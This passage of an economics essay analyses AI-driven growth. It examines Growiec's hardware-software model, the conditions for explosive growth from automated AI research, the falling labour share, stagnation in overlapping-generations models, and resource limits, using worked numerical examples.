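The size of the acceleration depends mainly on how much abundant software would raise output per machine. A simple illustration shows how uncertain that is. It uses round numbers for saving and depreciation and one figure from *Hardware and software*, so it is not a forecast by Growiec and his co-authors.

Suppose people save 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, and output is a third of capital. Growth through accumulation is then 0.25 × ⅓ − 0.05, or 3.3 percent a year. In the calibration for the United States, hardware earns 44 percent of income. If software becomes unlimited, output per unit of hardware rises by a factor of

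(1/0.44)^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between hardware and software. This is the same formula that gives the ceiling on output under partial automation. The difference is that the scarce input is now hardware, which the economy can keep building.

| Elasticity between hardware and software | Rise in output per machine with unlimited software | Growth with 10 times today's software per machine | Growth with 1,000 times | Growth with unlimited software |
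|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 12 percent | 14 percent | 14 percent |
| 0.6 | 3.4-fold | 15 percent | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| 0.83 | 60-fold | 22 percent | 120 percent | 500 percent |

The elasticity of 0.83 comes from the calibration in *Hardware and software*. Growiec and his co-authors cite 0.6, the usual estimate for capital and labour, for comparison. Both values mean the inputs are complements, and economists might find it hard to tell them apart using past data. Yet one gives long-run growth of 24 percent a year and the other 500 percent.

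The gap is much smaller when software is only ten times as plentiful as today. The extreme result assumes that an elasticity chosen to fit data from 1968 to 2019 still holds in an economy with thousands or millions of times as much software per machine, which nobody has observed. Spillovers also affect how soon such an economy could arrive. If knowledge grows by 20 percent a year, it increases a thousandfold in 38 years, compared with 110 years at 6.5 percent.

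A good way to judge these growth rates is by how long a machine takes to produce output equal to its own cost. Today that takes three years, if output is a third of capital. With unlimited software, it would take about 16 months at an elasticity of 0.5, a little over 10 months at 0.6, and 18 days at 0.83. The saving equation ignores the time it takes to build factories and power stations, which would matter a great deal at 18 days.

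The results are also sensitive to other assumptions:

- **Human muscle.** The table treats all of today's hardware as machines. In the calibration, human physical work provides 45 percent of hardware's contribution to output, and a growing stock of machines would have to do without a matching supply of it. Allowing for this cuts the long-run growth rates to about 5, 11 and 270 percent.
- **Depreciation.** *Hardware and software* uses a yearly depreciation rate of 2.6 percent for buildings and 31.5 percent for computers. An automated economy would probably have a larger share of computers. With average depreciation of 15 percent, the two lower elasticities would give growth of 4 and 14 percent. At the full computer rate, accumulation alone could not sustain growth in either case. That rate is probably too high for this model, though, because computers lose value partly when better ones appear.

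The model therefore reasonably supports a forecast of growth at several times today's rate, but not a precise figure. The lowest of these estimates, 4 or 5 percent a year, would hardly count as accelerated growth.

### Does Moore's law support a figure of 20 to 30 percent?

Growiec and his co-authors argue that output will eventually grow as fast as computing power, which they assume will keep growing at the pace of Moore's law. They put that pace at 20 to 30 percent a year, rather than calculating a growth rate from saving and output per machine. Growiec (2025), in *The Hardware-Software Framework*, repeats the argument for a general audience, and the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* keeps the same figure.

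*Hardware and software* attributes this figure to a 2011 study by Hilbert and López, but the study doesn't clearly support it. In the passage quoted from the study, general-purpose computing capacity had grown by 58 percent a year since the 1980s. The rates between 20 and 30 percent in that passage are for telecommunication capacity and stored information.

A more serious problem is that Moore's law describes improvements in chips, which the baseline model leaves out. In its saving equation, a unit of saved output buys the same amount of hardware every year, whereas actual computing power has grown so fast largely because a dollar buys more of it each year. If that continued for all hardware, growth would keep accelerating instead of settling at 20 to 30 percent. Growiec rules this out for the long run on thermodynamic grounds. The forecast therefore takes a growth rate from a period of rapid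 improvement and uses it in a model that assumes such improvement must end.

Computing has also grown from a small base. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2 percent of American GDP. A small sector can grow much faster than the economy by taking a larger share of investment, but only until computers and robots make up most of the capital stock. *The Economics of p(doom)* partly allows for this by excluding the computing power used to train the most advanced AI models, which has grown much faster than Moore's law. It also assumes that energy and other equipment won't become bottlenecks.

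An automated economy would need robots, buildings and power stations as well as chips, and Moore's law does not apply to most of this hardware. In the data from *Hardware and software*, American physical capital grew by only 2.8 percent a year from 1968 to 2019, despite the rapid growth of computing, and the price of that capital rose rapidly.

Growth of 20 to 30 percent is still possible in the model. With saving of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, output per unit of capital would have to rise from a third to between 1 and 1.4. An elasticity of 0.6 would be enough, if the less favourable assumptions about muscle and depreciation don't apply. The case for this range therefore depends on how productive machines become when software is abundant, and we can infer little about that from past growth in computing.

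### The falling labour share

*Hardware and software* predicts that the share of income going to workers will fall "precipitously toward zero" under full automation. Programs would do a growing share of the thinking, and less of total income would go to thinking of any kind, whether by people or programs, because hardware would be the scarce input.

People's share of software income could fall quickly. Suppose programs and people are perfect substitutes and start out doing equal amounts of thinking, and the work of programs relative to that of people then grows by 20 percent a year. People's share would drop from 50 percent to 14 percent after 10 years and 2.5 percent after 20. Most income would go to the owners of computers and robots. Owners of software would gain at first, but their share would also shrink as software became plentiful.

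A falling labour share need not mean falling wages, because total output would be growing rapidly. Growiec and his co-authors expect wages to stay constant if people and AI are perfect substitutes in competitive markets, and to grow more slowly than output if they are imperfect substitutes. With perfect substitutes, the model's equations also imply that pay for thinking would fall as thinking of every kind became abundant, while pay for physical work would level off because hardware is scarce. People would eventually earn most of their wages from physical work.

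Trammell and Korinek also expect the labour share to fall towards zero in most cases, but they are less certain about wages. In their models, wages can rise rapidly if machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, but can fall if firms move equipment from human workers to robots or if land becomes scarce. People may also keep some work, such as childcare, sport or religious services, because customers want a human to do it, just as Americans still spend money on horses long after motor vehicles took over most of their work.

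The shift of income from workers to owners could change the growth rate, because people who live mainly on wages tend to save less. If the shift raised saving from 25 to 35 percent of output, growth at an elasticity of 0.6 would increase from 24 to 35 percent a year. Saving and growth would fall instead if most of the capital belonged to retired people who were spending their wealth.

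## When would growth keep accelerating instead of settling at a higher rate?

In Growiec's main model, full automation raises the growth rate to a higher, constant level, because knowledge improves only the instructions that machines follow. The physical work a machine can do stays fixed, so output per machine has a ceiling. Growth keeps accelerating only if technology also makes the machines themselves more productive. More machines then produce more knowledge, which raises output per machine, and the extra output can be used to build more machines.

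### Technology that improves machines

Growiec considers continually accelerating growth in his 2025 slides by letting knowledge multiply hardware as well as software. Under full automation, the growth rate is still the saving rate times output per machine, minus depreciation, but output per machine no longer has an upper limit.

In the example economy, unlimited software raised output per machine to 2 units a year and growth to 35 percent. Suppose every doubling of knowledge also makes machines 10 percent more productive. The growth rate then rises to 39 percent after one doubling, 43 percent after two and 99 percent after ten. The doublings come faster and faster because the growing stock of machines does more research. If machines do all the research, the growth rate becomes infinite after about 22 years when φ is 0. Strong fishing out, with φ at −2.1, delays this to about 63 years.

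With only partial automation, better machines add to the supply of hardware, which is already plentiful compared with human thinking. Growth is therefore constant if φ is 1 and fades if φ is below 1, as in the main model. The results differ only when φ is above 1. Researchers in the main model then run short of equipment, which holds growth to a constant rate, but if the equipment keeps improving, growth explodes.

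Growiec calls this kind of technical change hypothetical. He objects on thermodynamic grounds that no machine can do more physical work than its energy supply allows. For example, an electric motor that already turns 90 percent of its electricity into motion can increase the motion it gets from each unit of electricity by at most a ninth.

That rules out endless improvement, but a bounded improvement can still be large. If machines in the example economy could become at most twice as productive, growth would climb from 35 to 75 percent a year and stay there. With a tenfold limit, it would climb to 395 percent. The economy would have a period of explosive growth, then settle into accelerated growth at a much higher rate than the main model predicts.

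Thermodynamics also limits work only per unit of energy, whereas the growth rate depends on output per unit of investment. Engineers can raise the latter by building the same robot faster or from cheaper materials. These savings must have a limit too, but nobody can infer it from the efficiency of a motor.

### A condition for explosive growth

Growth can explode even if people still do part of the work. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, derive the condition from two equations:

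output = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

new knowledge per year = K^b × A^φ

A is knowledge, K is machines and L is a constant number of workers. Unlike in Growiec's main model, knowledge here raises the output of everything, including machines. In Joseph Zeira's 1998 model, on which Aghion and colleagues build, production consists of many tasks with fixed weights, and the exponent a is the combined weight of the tasks that machines do. The exponent b measures how strongly research responds to more machines. It equals 1 if machines do all the research and don't duplicate one another's work.

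Each equation gives one half of a feedback loop:

- **From knowledge to machines.** If knowledge rises by 1 percent, output rises by 1 percent at first. People invest part of the extra output in machines, which raises output again. In the end, the stock of machines is 1/(1−a) percent larger.
- **From machines to knowledge.** If the stock of machines rises by 1 percent, research produces b percent more discoveries a year. Knowledge grows until the changing difficulty of research offsets this gain, and ends up b/(1−φ) percent larger.

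Multiplying the two gives the effect of a full round. Growth explodes if

b / ((1 − φ)(1 − a)) > 1

If the value is above 1, growth keeps accelerating because each round adds more than the one before. If the value is exactly 1, growth is constant, and if it is lower, growth fades as long as the number of workers is constant.

| Share of production work that machines do (a) | φ = −2.1, b = 1 | φ = −2.1, b = 0.5 | φ = 0, b = 0.5 |
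|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.08 | 0.54 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5 |

The usual estimate of φ for the American economy is −2.1. At that value, and with today's textbook weight of one third on capital in production, even fully automating research would not make growth explode, because the feedback loop would have a strength of only 0.48. For growth to explode, machines would also have to do more than about 68 percent of production work.

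A loop that barely exceeds the threshold of 1 changes little for a long time. If output is already growing by 3 percent a year and machines never wear out, the singularity is about 2,000 years away when a is 0.7. With a stronger loop, where a is 0.9, it is about 230 years away.

The value of φ has to match how the model measures knowledge. Here, 1 percent more knowledge raises total output by 1 percent, so A corresponds to total factor productivity (TFP), and the TFP-based estimate of −2.1 is the right one. The same data give a φ of about −1.1 for labour-augmenting knowledge, and using that value in the formula would wrongly lower the threshold for a from 68 to 52 percent. The −1.1 estimate also assumes a capital weight of one third, so unlike the TFP-based estimate, it changes as automation advances.

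Duplicated research affects both b and φ. If duplication halves the effect of extra research effort, b is 0.5 and the estimate of φ rises to about −0.8. The strength of the loop is then 0.42 when a is one third and 0.93 when a is 0.7. Machines would therefore have to do a little more of the work before growth exploded.

Zeira's model predicts that growth and capital's share of income should both rise as automation advances, but both stayed roughly constant for most of the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues explain this with the "cost disease" that William Baumol described in 1967. Sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, become a smaller part of the economy, while slow ones, including many services, become larger. Similarly, as machines make the tasks they do cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that people still do. The value of a can therefore stay well below 1 even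 when machines do almost everything, and the same effect in research can prevent an explosion.

### Feedback between research fields

Treating knowledge as a single stock hides large differences between fields. Chip research has much higher returns than research in the economy as a whole, and progress in one field can speed up another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network of research sectors to capture these differences and spillovers.

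Their model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better software makes AI researchers more productive, they design better chips, and those chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, which pays for more research. Diminishing returns to ideas work against both loops. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome those diminishing returns.

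The general version of this condition uses a matrix, a table in which each entry gives the percentage by which yearly progress in one area rises when the level of another area rises by 1 percent. Growth explodes if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures how strongly all the loops reinforce one another, is above 1.

A simpler rule works when every improvement adds proportionally to the supply of AI research labour. Growth explodes if the share of research that AI does in each field, multiplied by that field's return to research, adds up to more than 1 across all fields. The return to research is the number of times the technology doubles when research effort doubles.

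*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note from Forethought, roughly estimates the return to research at about 1 for software and about 5 for chips. If AI did all software research and 5 percent of chip research, the returns weighted by the share automated would sum to 1 × 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.25, which is above the threshold of 1 for accelerating growth. Software research alone would be exactly at the threshold, and chip research alone would be far below it at 0.25. A little automation in one field can therefore turn steady growth in another into growth that keeps accelerating.

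Davidson and colleagues find the same kind of effect in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. When they automate all software research and only 5 percent of research in the other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years.

Such a short time is less surprising given that the efficiency of AI software already roughly triples every year. If AI does all software research with a fixed amount of computing power and no duplicated work, efficiency becomes infinite after 5.5 years with a return of 1.2, and after 19 years with a return of 1.05. With a return of 0.9, it never becomes infinite. The simulation therefore depends heavily on returns that researchers know only roughly.

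Estimates of the return for software are rough. In Forethought's note, they range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for problem-solving programs. A study that tries to include improvements in capability as well as efficiency gives 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The note is based on mathematical work, then still forthcoming, by Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who co-wrote the 2026 paper with others.

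| What AI and robots can improve without people | Estimated return for the newly added loop | Rough probability that progress accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 1, perhaps slightly higher | 50 percent |
| Software and chip designs | about 4 | 75 percent |
| Software, chip designs and the number of chips | above 1 | 90 percent |

The probabilities are Forethought's own judgements, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The figure of 4 for chips is also partly a judgement. Forethought started from a measured return of 5, counted only the part that comes from human thinking, doubled the result because better chips also allow more capable models, and then reduced it because the easiest improvements are gone.

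The reasoning is strongest for the loop that produces more chips. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and chip factories, so output at least keeps pace with inputs, and any improvement in robot technology pushes the return above 1. Scarce raw materials could push it back down. This loop also needs the most automation, because robots must be able to do all the physical work.

### What bottlenecks do

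Davidson and colleagues find that their result holds despite bottlenecks as long as task automation advances fast enough. Speed matters because a feedback loop weakens when one of its inputs becomes scarce.

Suppose AI can do research tasks worth 99 percent of spending, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and the return to research is 1.2. At first, the strength of the loop is 0.99 × 1.2, or about 1.19, so progress accelerates. But as AI labour becomes plentiful, more of the value of research comes from the remaining tasks, which only people can do. Once AI labour has grown about 20-fold, the loop's strength falls below 1. After a 99-fold increase, AI accounts for only half the value of research, and the strength is 0.6.

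Progress can keep accelerating if the human-only part of research shrinks as AI labour grows. Suppose that part has fallen from 1 percent to 0.01 percent by the time AI labour has grown 99-fold. AI then still accounts for 99 percent of the value of research, and progress keeps accelerating. For this to continue, the human-only share has to fall about as fast as AI labour grows. That gets harder as AI labour grows faster, so growth may accelerate for a few years and then stop accelerating.

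Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data as possible bottlenecks besides people. AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them on. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can replace computing power for experiments have been inconclusive. Better algorithms have mostly helped very large models, but researchers may have concentrated on such algorithms because computing power was growing. If it stopped growing, human and AI researchers might look for methods that suit smaller training runs.

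A bottleneck can also lie inside the technology. Suppose training a model has two necessary parts that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that part no longer needed any computing power, training would still use half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while AI works on the parts it is good at, then stalls unless it learns to improve the rest.

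An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, shows a similar pattern on a small scale. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. The agents' results come from a single run on one problem, so they are weak evidence about AI research in general.

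### Is AI research accelerating itself yet?

Davidson and colleagues examine what would happen if software research were fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough today. They multiply three quantities, and progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1:

return to research × response of research effort to AI capabilities × response of capabilities to better algorithms

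They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training uses 2.7 times as much computing power. If better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, raising the score by one point takes a roughly 15 percent improvement in algorithms.

That figure gives the threshold for acceleration. With a return to research of 1, a 15 percent rise in research effort improves algorithms by 15 percent. So if one extra point makes research 15 percent more productive, it produces enough progress for the next point to arrive just as quickly. If the gain is larger, each point arrives faster than the last. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two successive models from Anthropic, differ by one point. To reach the threshold, the newer model would have had to make the company's research 15 percent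 more productive than the older one did.

Nobody has measured the gain directly. Cunningham and colleagues start from February 2025, when studies found no clear benefit from AI for software engineers. Models had gained 16 points by the time of Claude Opus 4.8, and engineers at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold of 15 percent, which would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

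The true gain was probably smaller than 9 percent per point. People tend to overstate how much AI helps them, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling over 16 points would be only 4 percent per point. Research also needs computing power, so total research effort rises by less than engineers' productivity.

Other assumptions matter just as much. The threshold depends on the return to research, which depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table uses the same published estimates as before and assumes that research effort triples every year.

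| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.4 | 42 percent |
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18 percent |
| 3 times | 1 | 15 percent |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7 percent |

With the highest estimate, the threshold drops to 7 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough. The calculation therefore only moderately supports the view that AI research is not yet accelerating by itself.

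Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because the early models were too weak to do useful research work. An average over 16 points can hide such a change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the gain would have been 19 percent per point, above the threshold. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of its research computing used to run coding models also suggests that AI has recently become much more useful in research. The increase could also mean that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the estimated return.

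The 15 percent threshold leaves out the economic loop, in which better AI earns money that pays for more computing power and data. Including this loop makes acceleration easier. It already operates within individual companies, where better models bring in more revenue and investment even if national output barely changes. But it cannot continue for long unless the rest of the economy grows too. If spending on AI tripled every year, it would go from 1 percent of GDP to all of GDP in just over four years.

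### Acceleration without a singularity

Equations like those of Aghion and colleagues treat feedback as continuous, so each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this assumption makes a singularity look easier to reach than it is. Designing and training a better model takes time, and so does building a better chip factory. Ord calls the time needed for one round of feedback the generation time.

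Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, then after about four years the process settles at one doubling a month. Speed then rises 4,096-fold each year, but this growth rate is constant. If each doubling takes at least a year because someone has to build a factory, speed can at most double each year.

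Ord proves that a singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time. If the generation time has a positive lower limit, larger gains in each round can keep the growth rate rising forever, but the level stays finite at every date. For instance, growth of 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on would be explosive, but the level would never become infinite.

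Ord thinks the generation time very likely has a lower limit. If each round also brings roughly the same percentage gain, progress starts at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI takes over, settles at a much faster constant rate, and finally slows as the technology approaches its limits. Explosive growth is then a transition between two constant rates. Davidson and colleagues' equations could still describe that transition well, but their singularity would mark the point where some limit they omit starts to constrain growth.

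This also makes a singularity hard to predict from data, because a few years of rising growth rates are consistent with a singularity, with endless acceleration that never reaches one, and with a shift to faster constant growth. Measuring the generation time would be more informative, and Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report it.

### From better AI to higher output

AI capabilities could explode without an explosion in output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which are enough to speed up AI research by improving algorithms, from the broad capabilities that the wider economy needs. AI is easy to train to improve algorithms because programs can quickly check whether a new one runs faster. Much other work has no such test, so AI might improve very rapidly at programming and mathematics but slowly at management or nursing. Progress could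 still spread, for example if AI researchers discovered how to make models learn new jobs from a few examples.

The choice of measure can also make an explosion look larger than it is. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. That time becomes infinite if the system never makes one, which is useful but does not make the system infinitely capable. Similarly, models by Davidson and colleagues, among others, track how efficiently AI uses computing power. Infinite efficiency would supply unlimited AI labour of a given quality, but that labour might still be unable to do some tasks.

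If physical technology stayed the same, unlimited AI labour would be, in Growiec's terms, an explosion of software alone. It would bring a limited gain in output under partial automation and fast but constant growth under full automation. For output to explode too, AI would have to keep improving robots, power stations and factories, and firms would have to build the improved versions.

Physical investment also faces obstacles that software doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations like these lengthen the generation time of every loop that needs new computing power, and robots cannot prevent them by building faster.

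## Could an economy stagnate even after full automation?

It could, because full automation only makes fast growth possible. Growiec's growth rate, which is saving times output per unit of hardware minus depreciation, is positive only if

saving rate > depreciation rate / output per unit of hardware

Suppose unlimited software raises output to 0.76 a year per unit of hardware, the most cautious of the earlier estimates before any allowance for human muscle. If 5 percent of machines wear out each year, people must save more than 0.05 / 0.76, or 6.6 percent of output, for the economy to grow at all. They would have to save 9.2 percent to match today's growth of about 2 percent. If average depreciation is 15 percent, the minimum saving rate for any growth rises to 20 percent, close to the 20 to 25 percent assumed so far.

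Because *Industry 4.0* takes the saving rate as given, it cannot show whether automation would itself change how much people save.

### When wages pay for all investment

Automation could reduce saving by reducing wages. Economists study this with overlapping-generations models, in which each person lives for two periods. The young work and save part of their wages, and the old live on those savings and leave no inheritance. Each generation therefore has to pay for the next stock of capital out of its wages. If wages stop growing, capital stops growing too, however productive the machines are.

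In *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, Gasteiger and Prettner (2022) find that automation prevents long-run growth in a model with overlapping generations, because it holds down the wages that pay for investment. The same economy would grow forever by adding machines in a standard model where all savers are alike and live forever.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) show in *Robots* how an economy could stagnate even after full automation. They define a robot as capital that produces output without labour. The simplest version of their model has a single good, which can be made by people using ordinary machines or by robots alone. The young save 30 percent of their wages, ordinary machines earn 33 percent of the income from what they and people produce together, and all capital wears out within a generation.

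The table applies their equations to an economy that starts without robots and produces 100 units per generation. Robots that each produce twice their cost then become available.

| | Before robots | When robots arrive | Every later generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machines | 20.1 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| Robots | 0 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Wages | 67 | 60.8 | 60.8 |
| Income of the retired | 33 | 40.2 | 36.5 |
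| Total output | 100 | 101 | 97.3 |
| Saving by the young | 20.1 | 18.2 | 18.2 |

Robots return twice their cost, while an ordinary machine at first returns only 1.64 times its cost, so investors move money into robots until ordinary machines are scarce enough to return twice their cost too. Workers are left with a quarter fewer machines, and their wages fall by 9 percent. Output still rises slightly, because the existing capital is now more productive. But the young save 30 percent of their wages, which are now lower, so the next generation has less capital, and output ends up almost 3 percent below where it started. After that, wages, saving, capital and output stay the same from one generation to the next.

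The only generation that gains is the one that earned the old wage of 67 and then retired on 40.2 instead of 33. Later generations have more to spend in old age but less in youth. They are worse off overall, because the model gives spending in youth a weight of 70 percent.

Sachs and his co-authors simulate a larger shock, in which robot productivity rises from 1.25 to 2. Their formulas imply that wages and capital fall by 21 percent, and that output rises by about 1 percent before settling 8 percent below its starting level. These figures overstate the damage because, with their parameters, nobody would build robots with a productivity of 1.25. Ordinary machines would earn a higher return, and the formulas give a negative number of robots at the start.

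Growth stops because the economy saves too little. A robot that makes 2 units and lasts one generation can sustain growth only if the economy saves more than half of its output, and this economy saves 19 percent. If robots did multiply, wages would become a smaller share of output and the saving rate would fall further.

The outcome changes if people also make something that robots cannot. In the full version of the model by Sachs and colleagues, households spend half of their budget on goods that robots can make and half on services that require people. As goods become abundant, services become relatively expensive, which can raise wages and saving. Once people work only in services, the stock of capital is multiplied in each generation by

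(1 − β)(1 − φ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − α)φ(1 − β)) × robot productivity

Here β is the share of spending on robot-made goods, α is capital's share of income in services, and φ is the share of wages that the young spend (unrelated to knowledge spillovers). With β at 0.5, φ at 0.7 and α at 0.33, the fraction is 0.13, so growth requires robots that produce more than 7.6 times their cost. If they produce 10 times their cost, capital grows by 31 percent per generation, or less than 1 percent a year if a generation lasts 30 years.

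Below the threshold, the economy can alternate between two states. When robots take over all goods production, wages fall and the next generation has less capital. Firms then hire people to make goods again, wages recover, and saving rises enough for robots to take over production again.

Work that only humans can do limits growth in Growiec's model, but it supports growth here because its scarcity raises the wages that pay for new machines. However, an economy that still needs such work is only partly automated, and it would lose this source of growth if robots could do the work too.

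### Owners of capital can save too

Stagnation in these models depends on assuming that nobody saves out of capital income. Trammell and Korinek say this work focuses on the case where impatient retirees hold most of the capital. But capital owners currently tend to save more of their income than wage earners do.

If each unit of hardware produces 0.76 units of output a year and 5 percent of hardware wears out, capital earns 71 percent a year after replacement. Saving 6.6 percent of output is just enough to replace the worn-out hardware. So once wages are a negligible part of income, the economy stagnates only if capital owners as a group consume their entire 71 percent return every year.

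Trammell and Korinek use a standard equation for how people spread their spending over time:

growth rate of spending = (return on capital − impatience) / η

Impatience is the yearly rate at which people discount the future, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If the return is 71 percent, impatience is 1 percent and η is 2, a common textbook value, owners would increase their spending by 35 percent a year and save about 53 percent of output to do so, eight times the minimum. For growth to be as low as 2 percent a year, η would have to be 35.

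The two-period life cycle also makes accumulation look harder than it is. A robot that returns twice its cost over 30 years earns only 2.3 percent a year. For capital to keep growing without any saving from wages, retirees would then have to leave more than half of their wealth to heirs who reinvested it all. But savings that earned 20 percent a year would grow 237-fold in 30 years, and a bequest of less than half a percent of that wealth would be enough. This kind of stagnation is therefore most plausible when robots are good enough to lower wages but not productive enough to multiply quickly.

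### Restoring saving through taxes or shared ownership

If low saving did become a problem, governments could correct it. *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization* (Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda, 2018) proposes taxing retirees' capital income and giving the money to the young. In the example, a 31 percent tax on retirees' net return would raise the 6.2 units the young need to make up for their lost wages. The young would again have 67 units and save 20.1, and output would stay at 101. Retirees would keep 34 units, more than the 33 they had before robots, so every generation would gain. In the larger shock simulated in the 2015 paper, the tax has to be about 70 percent.

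The model assumes that people save the same share of their income whatever the return, so this tax doesn't discourage saving. A 70 percent tax could have a large effect on real savers, especially if they could move their capital abroad.

The transfer also prevents a decline but does not produce lasting growth. Even if the young received everything the robots made, they would save only 30 percent of it. The savings from each robot's output would buy only 0.6 of a new one, so the stock of robots would not grow. Shared ownership could produce lasting growth if a public fund owned the robots and reinvested its income directly. A fund that put more than half of its robots' output into new robots would keep their number growing, and it could distribute the rest to the public.

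Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, in *Robots Are Us*, also find that automation can leave everyone poorer in the long run and that carefully designed redistribution can prevent this. They warn that blunt measures, such as restricting the supply of labour or weakening intellectual property rights, would make matters worse.

Stagnation from low saving could thus last indefinitely, but only while ownership, saving habits and policy all stayed unfavourable.

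### Who would buy the output?

The overlapping-generations models above stagnate because people save too little, although Benzell and his co-authors describe their result as supply reducing demand, which sounds like a shortage of customers. The demand-side worry, which corresponds to Hansen's older meaning of secular stagnation, is that people would save more than firms could find a use for.

Suppose workers spend 90 percent of their income and owners of capital spend 60 percent. If workers' share of total income falls from 60 to 10 percent, consumer spending falls from 78 to 63 percent of income. Firms would have to raise investment from 22 to 37 percent to fill the gap. If they didn't, some output would go unsold, and they would cut production even though their machines could make more.

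The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) describes an extreme version of this worry, in which owners spend all their income on building more capital. Production would outpace consumption, profits would collapse, and the new capital would be as useless as China's empty "ghost cities". The post is sceptical of explosive growth in general but doesn't regard weak demand as a permanent limit. It attributes shortfalls in demand to unstable money and credit, which central banks and governments can offset.

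Full automation should also make weak demand easier to cure. Investment would be very profitable, so firms would want to borrow, and people who expected to be much richer soon would want to spend some of that future income now. Both would push interest rates up. The spending equation can be rearranged to give the interest rate:

interest rate = impatience + η × expected growth of spending

If people expect their spending to grow by 20 percent a year, with impatience of 1 percent and η at 2, the interest rate is 41 percent. Central banks would then have plenty of room to cut rates, unlike in the situation Summers described.

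This argument is weaker for people who own little capital. A worker who expects to lose their wages has a reason to save more now, even if the economy as a whole is about to boom. Firms may also be unable to invest quickly if chips, electricity or building permits are in short supply. If workers lost income before investment rose, the economy could fall into a serious slump. The slump would delay growth rather than end it, because the investments would still be profitable once supplies caught up, and governments could support spending in the meantime.

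Growth could also end because people had no use for more output. The Foundation's post points out that the rich still have only 24 hours in a day, and that a collector with far more cars than he can drive is in effect saving. In the spending equation, this means η rises as people get richer. If it rose without limit, owners would eventually stop giving up present spending for future growth. Growth could then end permanently, but nobody would lack anything they wanted.

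### Land, energy and minerals

Machines that can build more machines still cannot build more land, and the Earth holds limited amounts of energy and minerals. Trammell and Korinek show that if such an input is fixed and complements everything else, growth eventually stops even when machines do all the work. The share of income going to the input's owners then rises towards 100 percent.

How soon this would happen depends on how easily machines can replace natural inputs. The table starts from a fully automated economy that saves 25 percent of its output and loses 5 percent of its hardware to depreciation each year. At first, each unit of hardware produces 0.76 units of output a year, natural inputs earn 5 percent of income, and output grows at 13 percent a year. Technology is assumed not to improve.

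| Elasticity between natural inputs and everything else | Years until growth falls to 2 percent | Output when growth stops (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 | 15 |
| 0.8 | about 100 | about 1,700 |
| 1 | about 360 | about 100 billion |

All three economies eventually stagnate, but only the first would do so within a working lifetime. The Foundation's post objects that growth through accumulation is a knife-edge case, because it fades if returns to capital diminish even slightly. The post is right that growth eventually fades, as in the bottom row, but this takes centuries when the fixed input is unimportant and easy enough to replace. Technology that makes better use of natural inputs would prolong growth in all three economies, and at an elasticity of 1, steady technical progress would sustain it permanently.

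Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will impose a hard limit in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. If machines were poor substitutes for resources and technology had not compensated, that share should have risen as capital accumulated, but it isn't noticeably rising. Rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so miners can extract more of them as long as they have the energy. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it.

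That 5,000-fold margin in energy use would run out much sooner if growth were fast. Energy use would take about 430 years to increase 5,000-fold at 2 percent a year, but only 47 years at 20 percent. Doubling the output from each unit of energy would allow only about four more years of growth at the faster rate.

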